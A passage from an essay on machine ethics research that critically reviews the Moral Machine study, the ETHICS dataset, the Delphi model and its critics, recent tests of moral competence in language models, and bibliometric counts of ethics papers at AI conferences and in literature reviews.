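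This has the structure of Danielson's prisoner's dilemma. Everyone is safer if all cars minimise deaths, but each buyer does better with a car that protects its passengers. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan worried that a law requiring cars to sacrifice passengers to save more people could lead to more deaths by delaying the switch to safer cars. Suppose self-driving cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and the law would prevent 10 more. If the law deterred 2% of buyers, the delay would lead to 20 deaths a year, twice as many as the law would prevent.

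Nobody could buy these cars in 2015, so the purchase ratings are a rough guide to what people would do. The scenarios also specify who will die, which a real car could seldom predict with certainty.

### Forty million decisions

Edmond Awad joined Bonnefon, Shariff, Rahwan and others to study the question through a website, the Moral Machine, where visitors chose which of two possible crash outcomes they preferred. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), published in *Nature*, drew on about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine factors: the victims' species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were crossing legally, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve.

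Awad and colleagues measured how much each factor changed the chance that a visitor would spare somebody. For age, the result was

P(spare the young) − P(spare the old) = 0.49.

Visitors' three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They spared the younger characters about 75% of the time, assuming the probabilities of sparing the young and sparing the old add up to 1. They also favoured people crossing legally and people of high social status.

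The team then grouped 130 countries by the similarity of their answers and found three clusters. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and had a much weaker preference for the young. The Southern cluster, mostly Latin American countries and some with French influence, had a stronger preference for the young and a much weaker preference for humans over pets.

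With forty million answers, random error is tiny, but the sample isn't representative. The participants were volunteers who had found a website, and young, educated men were heavily over-represented. Any comparison between countries in this data covers only their internet users.

Popular preferences can also be bad policy. In 2017 a German government commission ruled that a car facing an unavoidable accident must not distinguish between people by age, sex or other personal features. The website's visitors clearly disagreed with the commission about age. Awad and colleagues concluded that policymakers should know when a rule is likely to be unpopular, but did not conclude that the public was right.

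### Moral theories as test questions

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to know how much ordinary morality a language model had picked up. They released a dataset called ETHICS with their paper *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). It contains more than 130,000 short examples, divided into five tasks:

- *Commonsense morality*: did the narrator do something clearly wrong?
- *Justice*: is this a reasonable ground for treating somebody differently?
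- *Deontology*: is this a reasonable excuse, or a fair account of somebody's duty?
- *Virtue*: does this character trait fit the person described?
- *Utilitarianism*: which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it?

In 1991, Gips had considered much the same theories as specifications for a program that nobody could write. Hendrycks and colleagues turned them into questions whose answers a computer could mark, leaving out true dilemmas and keeping examples on which labellers agreed.

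The justice and deontology tasks come in groups of four nearly identical examples, and a model scores only if it gets all four right. Guessing therefore earns

(1/2)⁴ = 6.25%.

A model that gets 86% of single examples right would score about 55% if its errors were independent. This scoring method makes it harder to succeed by reacting to a few suggestive words. The best model in the 2020 paper averaged about 71% across all five tasks on the ordinary test and 48% on a harder one. Even a perfect score would only show that a model can predict the labels, and a model that can do that may still behave badly.

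### Delphi and its 1.7 million judgements

The most ambitious attempt to train a program on such judgements was Delphi, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues described in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). Delphi takes a description of a situation and returns a verdict, such as "it's good" for "helping a friend" and "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news". The team, mainly from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and the University of Washington, started with an existing language model with 11 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They trained it further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements drawn partly from ETHICS.

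The figure of 1.7 million overstates how many judgements people made, because software multiplied the examples, as Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. From "it is kind to protect the feelings of others", for instance, it produced "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", along with an answer disagreeing with that statement. About 1.5 million of the judgements came from one source, and the people behind the data were mainly educated white Americans doing paid online tasks.

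The 2025 paper, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, compares Delphi with general-purpose models on unseen examples from the Norm Bank:

| Model | Norm Bank examples it had seen | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Delphi** | Most of 1.7 million | 92.8% |
| **GPT-3** | None | 60.2% |
| **GPT-3** | Up to 30 | 82.8% |
| **GPT-3.5** | None | 79.4% |
| **GPT-4** | None | 79.5% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that developers need to teach morality to language models explicitly. The table only modestly supports this. Seeing 30 examples raised GPT-3's score by more than 22 points and put it ahead of GPT-4, a much stronger model that had seen none. GPT-3 can hardly have learned morality from so few examples. It probably learned what kind of answer the test required, so much of Delphi's lead over the other models may reflect familiarity with the test.

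The score also depends on how finely the test divides the answers. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) gives Delphi's accuracy as 80.4% when it must choose between good, discretionary (optional) and bad, and 94.5% when good and discretionary count as one answer. Over 70% of the errors on the three-way test therefore came from confusing good acts with discretionary ones, which is much less worrying than approving of bad ones.

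Delphi's verdict on genocide was "wrong", but on genocide "if it creates jobs" it was "okay". Practising the drums was okay at 12:15 pm but rude at 12:30. It rated eating with the left hand in India as normal, although people there consider it unclean. Visitors to the public website soon collected worse examples. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, it was easy to get racist, sexist or pro-genocidal verdicts, and the site added a disclaimer within days. People had nevertheless sent Delphi more than four million queries by the time of the revised paper.

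To measure bias, the team combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people, giving 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to agree with 1.3% of them, or about 105. The rate was 6% for groups defined by wealth or class and zero for those defined by gender or sexual orientation. Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" cut the overall failure rate to 0.2%, so Delphi may have treated some of the original statements as descriptions of how the world is.

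The 2025 paper also describes a hybrid that adds rules to the trained model. For "mass genocide for greater good", on which Delphi's own verdict was neutral, the hybrid works in three steps:

1. It collects Delphi's verdicts on paraphrases and on the parts of the sentence. "Mass genocide" is bad, and "achieve a greater good" is good.
2. It adds verdicts from general rules, such as "do not kill".
3. It marks which verdicts contradict each other and looks for the set of answers that breaks the fewest logical constraints. Here it drops the neutral verdict and returns "bad".

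The rules come from Bernard Gert, whose list Gips admired in 1991 but didn't know how to program. Adding them raised accuracy by 3.7 points on deliberately difficult, morally charged questions but lowered it by 2.0 points on the Norm Bank. The gain is worth the loss if the difficult questions include ones about genocide, but it is small for so much added complexity.

### The objection from averaging opinion

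Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, objected to Delphi and, more briefly, to the Moral Machine on the grounds that predicting what people say is not the same as knowing what is right. They recalled a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess came very close. They argued that treating a moral question the same way is a category error, because it has no answer that can be checked as the ox's weight can. Majorities have supported slavery and persecuted gay people, and in parts of Europe they still support discrimination against Roma. A model trained on those majorities' judgements would repeat their views.

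Societies have corrected such views through argument and dissent, but people can't argue with an average. Talat and colleagues called the result "populism without democracy". They also argued that a program that returns "it's wrong" is making a moral judgement, whatever its designers intend, and that nobody is clearly answerable for it. The paid workers didn't give that verdict, and the program can't take responsibility for it.

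Jiang and colleagues replied in the revised version of their first paper. They compared Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral views since 1981 without endorsing them. They warned against using Delphi for advice and did not claim that anybody should obey it.

Delphi is only partly comparable to a survey, because it returns "it's wrong" rather than the share of Americans who disapprove. Its developers also used it to choose the more moral continuation of a story, and other researchers used it to steer reinforcement learning agents away from harmful actions in text games. In those uses, its verdicts decide what another program does, so they work as prescriptions.

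Talat and colleagues had also argued that conflicting judgements cannot produce a consistent ethics. The reply to this objection is stronger, because moral philosophers routinely begin with conflicting intuitions and revise them until they fit together. John Rawls called this method reflective equilibrium, and it allows a principle of justice to overrule a popular opinion. Delphi on its own collects opinions but does not revise them, which is why the team later added rules.

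Jiang and colleagues also suggested that averaging many judgements might approach moral truth, if there is one, as averaging many guesses approaches the number of marbles in a jar. They did not commit themselves to this view. Even if moral truth exists, the comparison needs a strong assumption, since

average judgement = truth + shared bias + average of individual errors.

Asking more people reduces only the last term. Prejudice is a shared bias, so another million answers from the same kind of person would not change it.

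### Larger models and the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine has since become a test for language models. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, put up to 10,000 of its dilemmas to each of 75 models and model settings, ranging from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters. For each one he calculated the weight of all nine factors and compared them with the human weights. The distance between a model and people is

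D = √ Σ (mᵢ − hᵢ)²,

where mᵢ is the model's weight for factor i and hᵢ is the human one. If S is the number of parameters, the distance falls roughly as

D ∝ S^(−0.10).

A model ten times as large is about 21% closer to human judgements, since 10^(−0.10) ≈ 0.79. Halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times as large. Size accounted for only half of the variation between models.

Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to people's judgements, especially if they were small. Takemoto's fitted equation implies that such reasoning narrows the gap by about 30% at 1 billion parameters and 9% at 100 billion. The sizes of the commercial models are estimates. Since 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, the newest systems may not follow the same trend.

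Closeness to the human average is also a doubtful goal. That average includes a preference for saving people of high social status, and it averages out the differences between the three clusters. A model that ignored status would score worse on this measure, although many people would think it behaved better. Takemoto acknowledges that most of the human answers came from Western countries and that the distance measures agreement with those answers, not with a universal moral standard.

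### From verdicts to reasons

Other researchers have revived the moral Turing test. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Eyal Aharoni and colleagues showed 299 American adults pairs of short moral evaluations, one by a person and one by GPT-4. Without knowing the source, participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on almost every quality, including virtue and trustworthiness. GPT-4 therefore passed a version of the comparative test that Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed in 2000. But participants did much better than chance when asked to identify the computer's evaluations, perhaps because these were better written. The experiment also had the weakness those three philosophers had warned about, since participants judged writing rather than conduct.

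A model may also judge a moral question well because it resembles questions the model has seen before. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, trained a model to name the moral value at stake in a situation. In their data, "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "not telling my mom I smoke weed" both carry the label disrespect for authority, though they share almost no words. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 210,000 examples, accuracy on new cases did not improve on one dataset and improved only slightly on another. Accuracy kept rising on a simpler task, telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Because the experiment used a 2018 model that is tiny by current standards, it is better evidence about this way of training than about what the largest models can do.

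In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticised existing tests for pointing out the morally important facts in advance, marking only the verdict, and seldom checking whether a model notices that it needs more information. They scored models on five skills: finding the relevant features, weighing them, giving reasons for them, reaching a coherent judgement and spotting missing information. In the first experiment, which used the usual short stories, six leading models generally did better than ordinary people. In the second, which buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, several did significantly worse. Tolmeijer and colleagues had found that most earlier machines needed a person to translate the situation for them first. The second experiment matters more than the first because it tests whether models can do that step themselves.

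A year later, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reported more encouraging results. The experiment added morally irrelevant noise to cases and asked eight models to list the relevant features. The noise changed how many features the models listed but had much less effect on the features' moral content. This is good evidence of stability but weaker evidence of sensitivity, because a model that overlooks the same important fact every time would also be stable.

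AI laboratories have joined this research as well as writing rules for their own models. In 2026, Haas, Bridgers and Manzini led a group from Google DeepMind and several universities that published a plan for better tests in *Nature*. They distinguish moral performance, or producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, or producing them for morally relevant reasons. A model can imitate moral reasoning because its training data contain the standard dilemmas and centuries of commentary on them.

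According to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, the group proposes, among other things, that testers invent cases that are new to the models, such as one in which artificial insemination makes a father and son half-brothers as well. Testers should also change both details that matter and details that don't. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. They should vary the format too, because models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Joshua May, a philosopher in the group, does not believe that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

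The newest proposals avoid comparing models with people. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) sets out structural conditions that a model's judgements should satisfy before anyone chooses its values. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026) tests whether a model's rankings are transitive. If a model puts honesty above loyalty and loyalty above obedience, it should also put honesty above obedience. A model that fails has no stable ranking. Passing does not show that the model's values are good, since a model with consistent but immoral values would also pass.

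These tests do not yet follow a common standard. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and urged the field to assess the quality of reasoning instead of the accuracy of verdicts. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* adds that rival tests use different definitions of competence and so produce different conclusions about the same abilities.

### Judging a machine nobody can inspect

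The Andersons could print the rule that MedEthEx used, but nobody can do this for a language model, whose decisions depend on billions of numbers. In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) argues that older standards for artificial moral agents no longer apply because they assumed that people could read a machine's reasoning. A model can explain its answer, but it may generate the explanation afterwards and omit what produced the answer.

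Brophy proposes ten criteria based mostly on behaviour. The machine should act in line with widely accepted norms, respond to context, hold to its values, recognise moral disagreement and withstand attempts to mislead it. It should also be trustworthy, accept correction, reveal at least some of its reasoning, work independently within limits and find new solutions to moral problems. Brophy illustrates the criteria with an imaginary self-driving bus. Brophy sets no passing score and concedes that several of the criteria are hard to measure.

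Brophy disagrees with Haas and colleagues about whether a machine's reasons matter if it behaves well. Brophy thinks a machine is good enough to use if it reliably acts as a decent person would, whether or not it understands anything. Haas and colleagues think competence is likely to be the best evidence that behaviour will stay good at scale. I find their argument more convincing for powerful systems, because testers can check only a small fraction of the situations a widely used model will meet, and a model that is right for irrelevant reasons could fail in the others. But a bus company could start using Brophy's criteria now, while no reliable test of competence exists.

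### New researchers and old references

Most of the people doing this work had not built ethical machines before. Bonnefon and Shariff studied human judgement, and the Delphi team consisted largely of language researchers. Talat and colleagues complained that Delphi represented almost only the views of computer scientists. The revised Delphi paper had a new co-author, the philosopher Regina Rini.

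This work had some links to the older field. Oren Etzioni, who wrote *The First Law of Robotics* with Daniel Weld, was a co-author of Delphi. The first version of the Delphi paper had "Towards Machine Ethics and Norms" in its title, and the revised version cites Weld and Etzioni, Moor, and Wallach and Allen. Takemoto's first reference is to the Andersons' 2011 collection. Brophy describes MedEthEx as a system of hard-coded rules, although it had learned its main rule from cases.

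The methods changed and new people arrived, some of whom knew the earlier work. The size of these studies doesn't show whether the older field grew. The 40 million decisions in the Moral Machine, for example, came from members of the public, not researchers. On a strict definition, the 2018 paper isn't machine ethics, because it measured what people prefer and didn't build a machine that acts on those preferences.

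Research on language models was also expanding very quickly, so papers on their moral judgement could have multiplied only because papers on everything else about them did. All 69 papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey are about language models, so the survey doesn't show whether the number of people building systems like GenEth rose or fell.

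## Ethics words in the titles of leading AI papers

Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, searched the titles of 110,108 papers for words related to ethics. Their data form an unusually long series on ethics in AI, starting in 1981, just after the usual end date of the first AI winter. They also claimed that ethical concern about AI "subsided inside the CS community" during the AI winter. If that is true, the later growth was a revival.

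### What they counted

The sample has 59,352 conference papers and 50,756 journal papers. Four of the conferences cover AI and machine learning: AAAI, IJCAI, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. The other two, ICRA and IROS, cover robotics. The journals range from specialist AI publications to general computing magazines such as Communications of the ACM and IEEE Computer.

Prates and colleagues looked for 28 ethics keywords:

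- *ethics and morality*: ethic, ethical, ethics, moral, morality, humane, humanity
- *law and responsibility*: law, rights, accountability, accountable, responsibility
- *privacy and security*: privacy, secure, security
- *work and society*: employment, unemployment, workforce, society, sustainability
- *prejudice*: machine bias, racism, racist
- *minds and deception*: sentience, sentient, fool, fooled, fooling

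The original list is alphabetical, and the words are grouped here only for convenience. The researchers left out "control", which in robotics nearly always refers to control systems, and "social", which mostly appeared in "social networks". They then checked the remaining matches by hand and removed papers unrelated to ethics.

For comparison, they made two lists of technical terms. The "classical" list has staples of the field such as planning, logic, reasoning and learning. The "trending" list has fashionable terms such as deep learning, neural network and self-driving. For each conference or journal and each year, they calculated

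average matches = keyword matches in titles / number of papers.

A title is a small target, so they checked what they were missing. Where they had abstracts, they worked out how often a keyword in a paper's abstract also appeared in its title. The answer was 11.53% for ethics keywords and 8.71% for the technical ones. Titles therefore miss most uses of both kinds of word, but they miss proportionately fewer of the ethics words. If titles contain ten technical keywords for every ethics keyword, the ratio in abstracts should be about

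10 × 11.53 / 8.71 ≈ 13.2.

So a search of abstracts should make ethics look even more marginal by comparison.

Searching both titles and abstracts should find far more ethics words than searching titles alone, perhaps nearly nine times as many. Yet Prates and colleagues report that adding abstracts made almost no difference to the frequencies, which peaked near 0.01 for AAAI and 0.004 for NIPS. This is hard to explain unless the abstract figures are on a different scale, such as matches per word.

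### Very few matches

In 2016 AAAI had 12 matches, or about 17 for every 1,000 papers. In 2017 it had 8. NIPS had 3 that year, about 4 per 1,000, and the two robotics conferences had one between them. The yearly figures for all six conferences add up to about 170 matches over 37 years, or one for every 350 papers.

Prates and colleagues saw signs of growing interest at AAAI and IJCAI and no clear trend at the other four. The growth at AAAI and IJCAI is partly due to the conferences getting larger. AAAI had twice as many matches in 2016 as in 2011, but its average per paper fell slightly, from 0.019 to 0.017. IJCAI went from 4 matches in 2005 to 9 in 2017, but its average was 0.011 in both years.

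The technical terms were far more common than the ethics terms throughout. The trending terms peaked in the late 1980s, when neural networks were in fashion, and rose again from the early 2010s, while the ethics terms did not rise comparably. Prates and colleagues called this "possibly troubling". But they had built both technical lists partly from the words that appeared most often in titles, so those words were bound to be more common. Almost any social topic would appear far less often than "learning" in the titles at a machine learning conference.

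Their firmest conclusion was that ethics had been largely absent from the *main tracks* of the leading conferences, and they suggested giving it tracks of its own. They acknowledged that the results might be different for workshops and smaller events. This caveat matters a great deal for machine ethics, because AAAI hosted the Arlington symposium in 2005, with 19 papers on the subject, yet the table records no ethics matches for AAAI that year.

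### Looking for a dip

Prates and colleagues made their claim about the AI winter in their introduction. They cited a 1993 history of AI for the term "AI winter" but gave no evidence that ethical concern had subsided. Their data cannot show whether it subsided during the first winter, because the series begins after that winter is supposed to have ended.

The second winter is a better test, since the series covers a few years before it. Grouping the matches by period gives:

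| Period | AI conferences | Robotics conferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1981–86** | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **1987–92** | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| **1993–99** | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| **2000–09** | 21 | 31 | 52 |
| **2010–17** | 88 | 9 | 97 |

The six conferences had 13 matches before 1993. The total more than tripled as the second winter set in, which appears to contradict the claim, but the increase came entirely from robotics, and one of the two robotics conferences only enters the table in 1989. At the AI conferences, the count went from 3 to 2 to 4.

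These numbers are too small to show whether ethical concern changed. If matches turn up at random, a count of 3 is consistent with an expected number anywhere from just under 1 to almost 9. Ethical concern at the AI conferences could have halved or doubled in 1987 without a noticeable change in the count. Comparing all 13 matches before 1993 with the 7 from 1993 to 1999 doesn't help much either. If each of the 20 matches had been equally likely to fall in either period, a split at least this uneven would still happen about a quarter of the time.

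Single papers can also dominate the averages. The highest believable average in the conference table is 0.023, for ICML in 1994, and it comes from one title at a conference with only about 43 papers. (AAAI's entry for 2004 gives an average of 1 from two matches, which must be a misprint.)

The later increase is too big to be chance. There were 8 matches in 2003 alone, more than in all of 1993–99. The conferences also grew, but hardly enough to explain a rise from 7 matches in seven years to 52 in ten. The increase can't be called a recovery, because the series has no earlier peak and a new subject would also grow from almost nothing.

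Other evidence points against the claim that computer scientists' concern "subsided". The papers by Gips and by Weld and Etzioni date from the second winter, when computer ethics was also expanding. A few papers cannot show that a whole profession was interested, but apart from Wiener's exchange with Samuel, there is little sign that computer scientists had been more concerned before.

### False matches and missed papers

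Several of the keywords have technical meanings. A "law" may be a control law, the formula that tells a robot's motors what to do, or a power law in statistics. "Security" may refer to encryption or to the scheduling of patrols, and "fooling" usually means tricking an image classifier. Checking by hand should catch such cases, but Prates and colleagues don't say who decided what counted as ethics or by what standard. They also don't list the titles that passed the check, so readers can't tell how many of the 31 robotics matches from 2000–09 reflect the new interest in roboethics and how many are about control laws.

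The journal figures clearly contain an error. According to the text, ethics keywords matched up to 0.08 of journal titles, but the column for a group of IEEE journals on AI, labelled "IEEE Trans. AI", reaches 0.32 in 1992, with 33 matches. That would mean roughly one ethics word for every three papers in journals about subjects like neural networks, fuzzy logic and speech processing.

The 0.08 may be a five-year average, since the charts group the years in fives, but it would still conflict with the column, which averages about 0.24 for 1990–94. Over the whole period, the column contains about 1,400 matches, four-fifths of the total for all the journals and eight times as many as the six conferences combined. A copying error or a search with the wrong list of words could explain this. Until somebody finds the cause, the journal figures are best ignored.

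The search also missed relevant papers, such as Clarke's two-part article in IEEE Computer in 1993 and 1994. Its title begins *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, but the keyword list has "law" and not "laws", and the table gives the magazine no matches in either year. AAAI's single match in 1994 is probably *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni's proposal for software that avoids doing harm, which presumably matched on "law". With so few matches in the 1990s, leaving out the plural makes a noticeable difference to the counts.

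The list also omits "fairness", "transparency" and "safety". Those words became central to AI ethics in the late 2010s, so the last years of the series probably understate the growth of the broader subject.

### The AI Index takes over

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) publishes the AI Index, an annual collection of statistics about AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) continued the Brazilian team's series, using the same six conferences and keywords. It says that papers on the ethics of AI more than doubled from 2015 to 2020, but its charts stop at 2019, when 70 titles contained an ethics keyword. The Brazilian team's table has 13 matches for 2015, so if the two sets of figures are comparable, the number rose more than fivefold by 2019.

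The rest of AI research was growing at a similar pace. According to Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report*, the number of AI papers on arXiv grew more than sixfold, from 5,478 in 2015 to 34,736 in 2020. The average number of ethics keywords per conference title stayed low.

Later editions instead count papers on "responsible AI" at six conferences. AAAI, ICML and NeurIPS remain from the earlier series, but ICLR, AIES and FAccT replace IJCAI and the two robotics conferences. ICLR is a machine learning conference, while AIES and FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, specialise in responsible AI. The search terms also changed, and there are now 62 in four groups: fairness and bias, privacy and data governance, security, and transparency and explainability.

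| Edition | Conferences | Searched for | Who checked the matches | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2021** | AAAI, ICML, NeurIPS, IJCAI, ICRA, IROS | 28 ethics words in titles | Prates and colleagues, by hand | 70 titles (2019) |
| **2025** | AAAI, ICML, NeurIPS, ICLR, AIES, FAccT | 62 responsible-AI terms | People | 1,278 papers (2024) |
| **2026** | Same as 2025 | Same as 2025 | People for ambiguous terms, a language model for the rest | 1,521 papers (2025) |

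The two series overlap in 2019, when the old method found 70 titles and the new one found 329 papers. Joining them into a single line would make ethics research appear to more than quadruple that year because of the change of method.

Within the new series, Reuel (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, gives 992 papers for 2023 and 1,278 for 2024, an increase of 28.8%. It is unclear whether these papers were submitted or accepted. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) had described the figures as conference submissions, including 213 on privacy and data governance in 2023. Reuel uses the same 213 but calls them accepted papers. The difference is large because conferences like these reject most submissions. "Accepted" is probably right for most of the data, since the team collected it from conference websites and repositories.

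Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* adds 1,521 papers for 2025, a rise of 19%. According to an appendix, this time people checked only the papers found through the most ambiguous terms, such as "bias", and a language model screened the rest by title and abstract. The totals for 2019 to 2024 are unchanged, so the new screening seems to apply only to 2025. It could account for some of the 19% if the model was more lenient than the human checkers, or hide some growth if the model was stricter.

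The figures for individual countries are another reason for caution. For 2024, the 2025 edition lists 669 papers from the United States and 268 from China. The 2026 edition lists 788 and 322 for the same year, although the worldwide total is unchanged. It also shows the American figure falling by half in 2025 while China's rises to 812. China may well have overtaken the United States, but such an abrupt reversal suggests that the method of assigning papers to countries also changed.

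The number of responsible-AI papers more than quadrupled in six years, mainly because the conferences accepted many more papers of every kind. Their share of all papers shows no steady upward trend. Stanford HAI puts it at about 8% for each of the four general conferences in 2025 and describes it as flat since 2019, although it changed considerably at some of them. Between 2023 and 2024, it fell from 13.8% to 9.0% at NeurIPS and rose from 3.4% to 8.2% at ICML.

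### Not a count of machine ethics

A paper on keeping the hospital robot's log of missed doses confidential would not be machine ethics, but it would match "privacy" in the older list and "data privacy" in the newer one. A machine ethics paper on when the robot should nag a patient would match the older list only if its title contained a word like "ethical", and it might not match the newer list at all.

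The older list includes "moral" and "ethics", although most of its words are about other things. The 62 newer terms include neither "moral" nor "machine ethics". Four contain "ethics" or "ethical", and one of those is "ethical hacking", which means breaking into a computer system with the owner's permission. "Causality" is also a search term, so a paper on inferring causes from data could count as responsible AI if it passed the screening. Security and safety is the largest group, with 641 papers in 2025, and has grown the fastest in absolute terms. It probably includes some alignment research and a lot of work on protecting AI systems from attackers.

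The newer terms leave out many papers at the specialist conferences. Only 55% of the papers at AIES in 2025 counted as responsible AI, although the whole conference is about AI, ethics and society. A paper on teaching a robot to keep its promises would probably not count unless it also discussed something like safety or transparency.

The older series gives a rough estimate of how visible machine ethics has been at the top conferences. It has about 170 matches, or fewer than five a year across six large conferences, and certainly not all of them are about ethical machines. The search missed some papers, including Clarke's, but it would have to have missed a great many for machine ethics to have been common at these conferences. Machine ethicists published mostly in workshops, symposium reports, edited books and philosophy journals, which none of these counts covers.

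## How large the specialist literature is, and how fast it has grown

Library databases cover many workshops, books and journals that counts of the leading AI conferences leave out. A reviewer can search these databases for the field's various names, read the results and keep the relevant papers. Few people have done this for machine ethics, and those who have kept only dozens of papers.

### From 706 results to 49 papers

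Tolmeijer and colleagues looked for ethical machines that somebody had built, or at least described well enough to build. They searched eight databases for the word "implementation" together with any of seven labels: "machine ethics", "artificial morality", "machine morality", "computational ethics", "roboethics", "robot ethics" and "artificial moral agents". They compiled this list by repeating the search with each new term they found until no more turned up. They set no date limit.

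The search returned 706 results, presumably with many papers duplicated across databases. Only 37 met the criteria. A paper had to be mainly about ethical behaviour, and its system had to be explicitly sensitive to ethical considerations. The team left out pure theory, books, theses, surveys of human moral opinion that nobody had used in a machine, and simulations of how ethics might evolve. If an author had described similar systems several times, the team kept only the fullest account. Checking related work and other publications by the same lead authors brought the total to 49 papers describing 48 machines.

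About a quarter of the papers (12 of 49) came from following leads. A keyword search can evidently miss many relevant papers, even when people who know the field choose the keywords.

The papers in the team's classification have these dates:

| Years | Papers |
|---|---|
| **1994–2003** | 2 |
| **2004–08** | 12 |
| **2009–13** | 7 |
| **2014–18** | 28 |

The busiest year was 2017, with ten papers. Only three date from 2018, probably because the team searched the literature that year, although the survey was not published until December 2020. More than half of the papers appeared in the last five years of the period.

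The dip after 2008 is too small to mean much. The rule of one paper per author makes the count closer to the number of new projects than to the number of papers written. It also makes the dates later, since the fullest account of a system is rarely the first.

The oldest entry in the set is Ashley and McLaren's 1994 work on comparing cases. This is only weak evidence that nobody built such machines earlier, because most of the seven labels came into use after 1994. The set also omits two systems from the early 1990s. Danielson published his programs in a book, which the criteria exclude. Weld and Etzioni's planner either had too little to do with ethics to meet the criteria or was never found, since they wrote about Asimov and "harm" rather than machine ethics. Adding both would bring the total for the 1990s to only three systems.

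The classification by ethical theory has 50 entries, because the Andersons' 2004 paper describes two programs with different theories:

| What the machine's ethics rests on | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules or duties** | 15 | 30% |
| **Consequences** | 9 | 18% |
| **Particular cases, without general principles** | 2 | 4% |
| **A mixture of theories** | 12 | 24% |
| **Whatever theory the user chooses** | 4 | 8% |
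| **Unclear** | 8 | 16% |

No system in this set was based solely on virtue ethics. About two-thirds used logic or explicit rules, alone or with another technique, and five used only learning.

These shares are approximate. Two philosophers and a computer scientist classified the theories and never agreed on four of the papers. When the team sent a draft to the systems' designers, 18 replied, and 12 of those proposed changes or extra citations, mostly minor.

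### The newer work on learning

Learning was a minor topic in machine ethics up to 2018. Vishwanath and colleagues searched for later work on it by combining "reinforcement learning" with the same seven labels and an eighth, "value alignment". They used seven of the same eight databases and included papers published before 4 January 2024.

Their search returned 605 results, of which they kept 62 papers according to their introduction, or 48 according to their account of the selection. Their tables cite 50 different papers, so 48 seems closer to the correct number. The number of papers per year rose steadily from 2020 and was highest in 2023, but that was also the last full year they covered, so the peak is not evidence of a later decline.

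Tolmeijer and colleagues had found two systems that used reinforcement learning, and within roughly five years Vishwanath and colleagues found about 50 papers. Part of the increase comes from looser criteria, because Vishwanath and colleagues accepted position papers with no working system, which the earlier team would have excluded. Reinforcement learning was also popular in those years, and nobody has worked out what share of its papers dealt with ethics.

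The raw numbers of search results are almost useless for measuring the size of the field. Scopus, a large commercial index of academic papers, supplied 34% of the results in the first review and 7% in the second. The Association for Computing Machinery's library supplied 2% in the first and 26% in the second. The most likely explanation is that some searches covered the full text of papers and others only titles, abstracts and keywords.

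Together, the two reviews cover roughly a hundred papers on designing ethical machines published by the end of 2023. That is a minimum, since neither covers machines built after 2018 without reinforcement learning, and the first omits purely philosophical work. Even several times as many would be a small literature. By comparison, *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) draws on 106,622 papers published at just 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024.

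Other surveys include many of the same papers, so adding their totals to these would count those papers twice. Vishwanath and colleagues compared three surveys and judged only Tolmeijer's to be systematic. They described the field as "not a very large area of research" and warned that no review is likely to be complete, because machine ethicists publish in so many places.

The number of papers is a poor measure of progress. By 2020, researchers had been proposing models of artificial moral agents for two decades, but none was close to replacing human judgement in difficult or ambiguous situations.

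### Robot ethics and its stray papers

Researchers who count papers on broader subjects have checked those papers less carefully. In *Roboethics: A Bibliometric Review*, Tyagi and Bhatnagar (2023) retrieved 1,405 documents for 2005 to 2021 from the Dimensions database and kept 567 after reviewing them for relevance. They do not give their search terms, so nobody can repeat the count.

The busiest year was 2019, with 68 documents. Tyagi and Bhatnagar report an average of 7.4 documents a year in the "first five years", which they date 2005–2010, and 50.6 a year from 2017 to 2021. But 2005–2010 covers six years. If they divided a six-year total of 37 documents by five, the correct average is 6.2. Output rose about sevenfold using the reported average, or eightfold using the lower one.

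Some of these documents have little to do with ethics. The most cited is an article in the *Journal of Service Management* about service robots that deal with customers. The third most cited describes the design of an artificial hand. Arkin's book on armed robots, the second most cited, is the only one of the three that is clearly about how a machine should behave.

### Four counts of AI ethics

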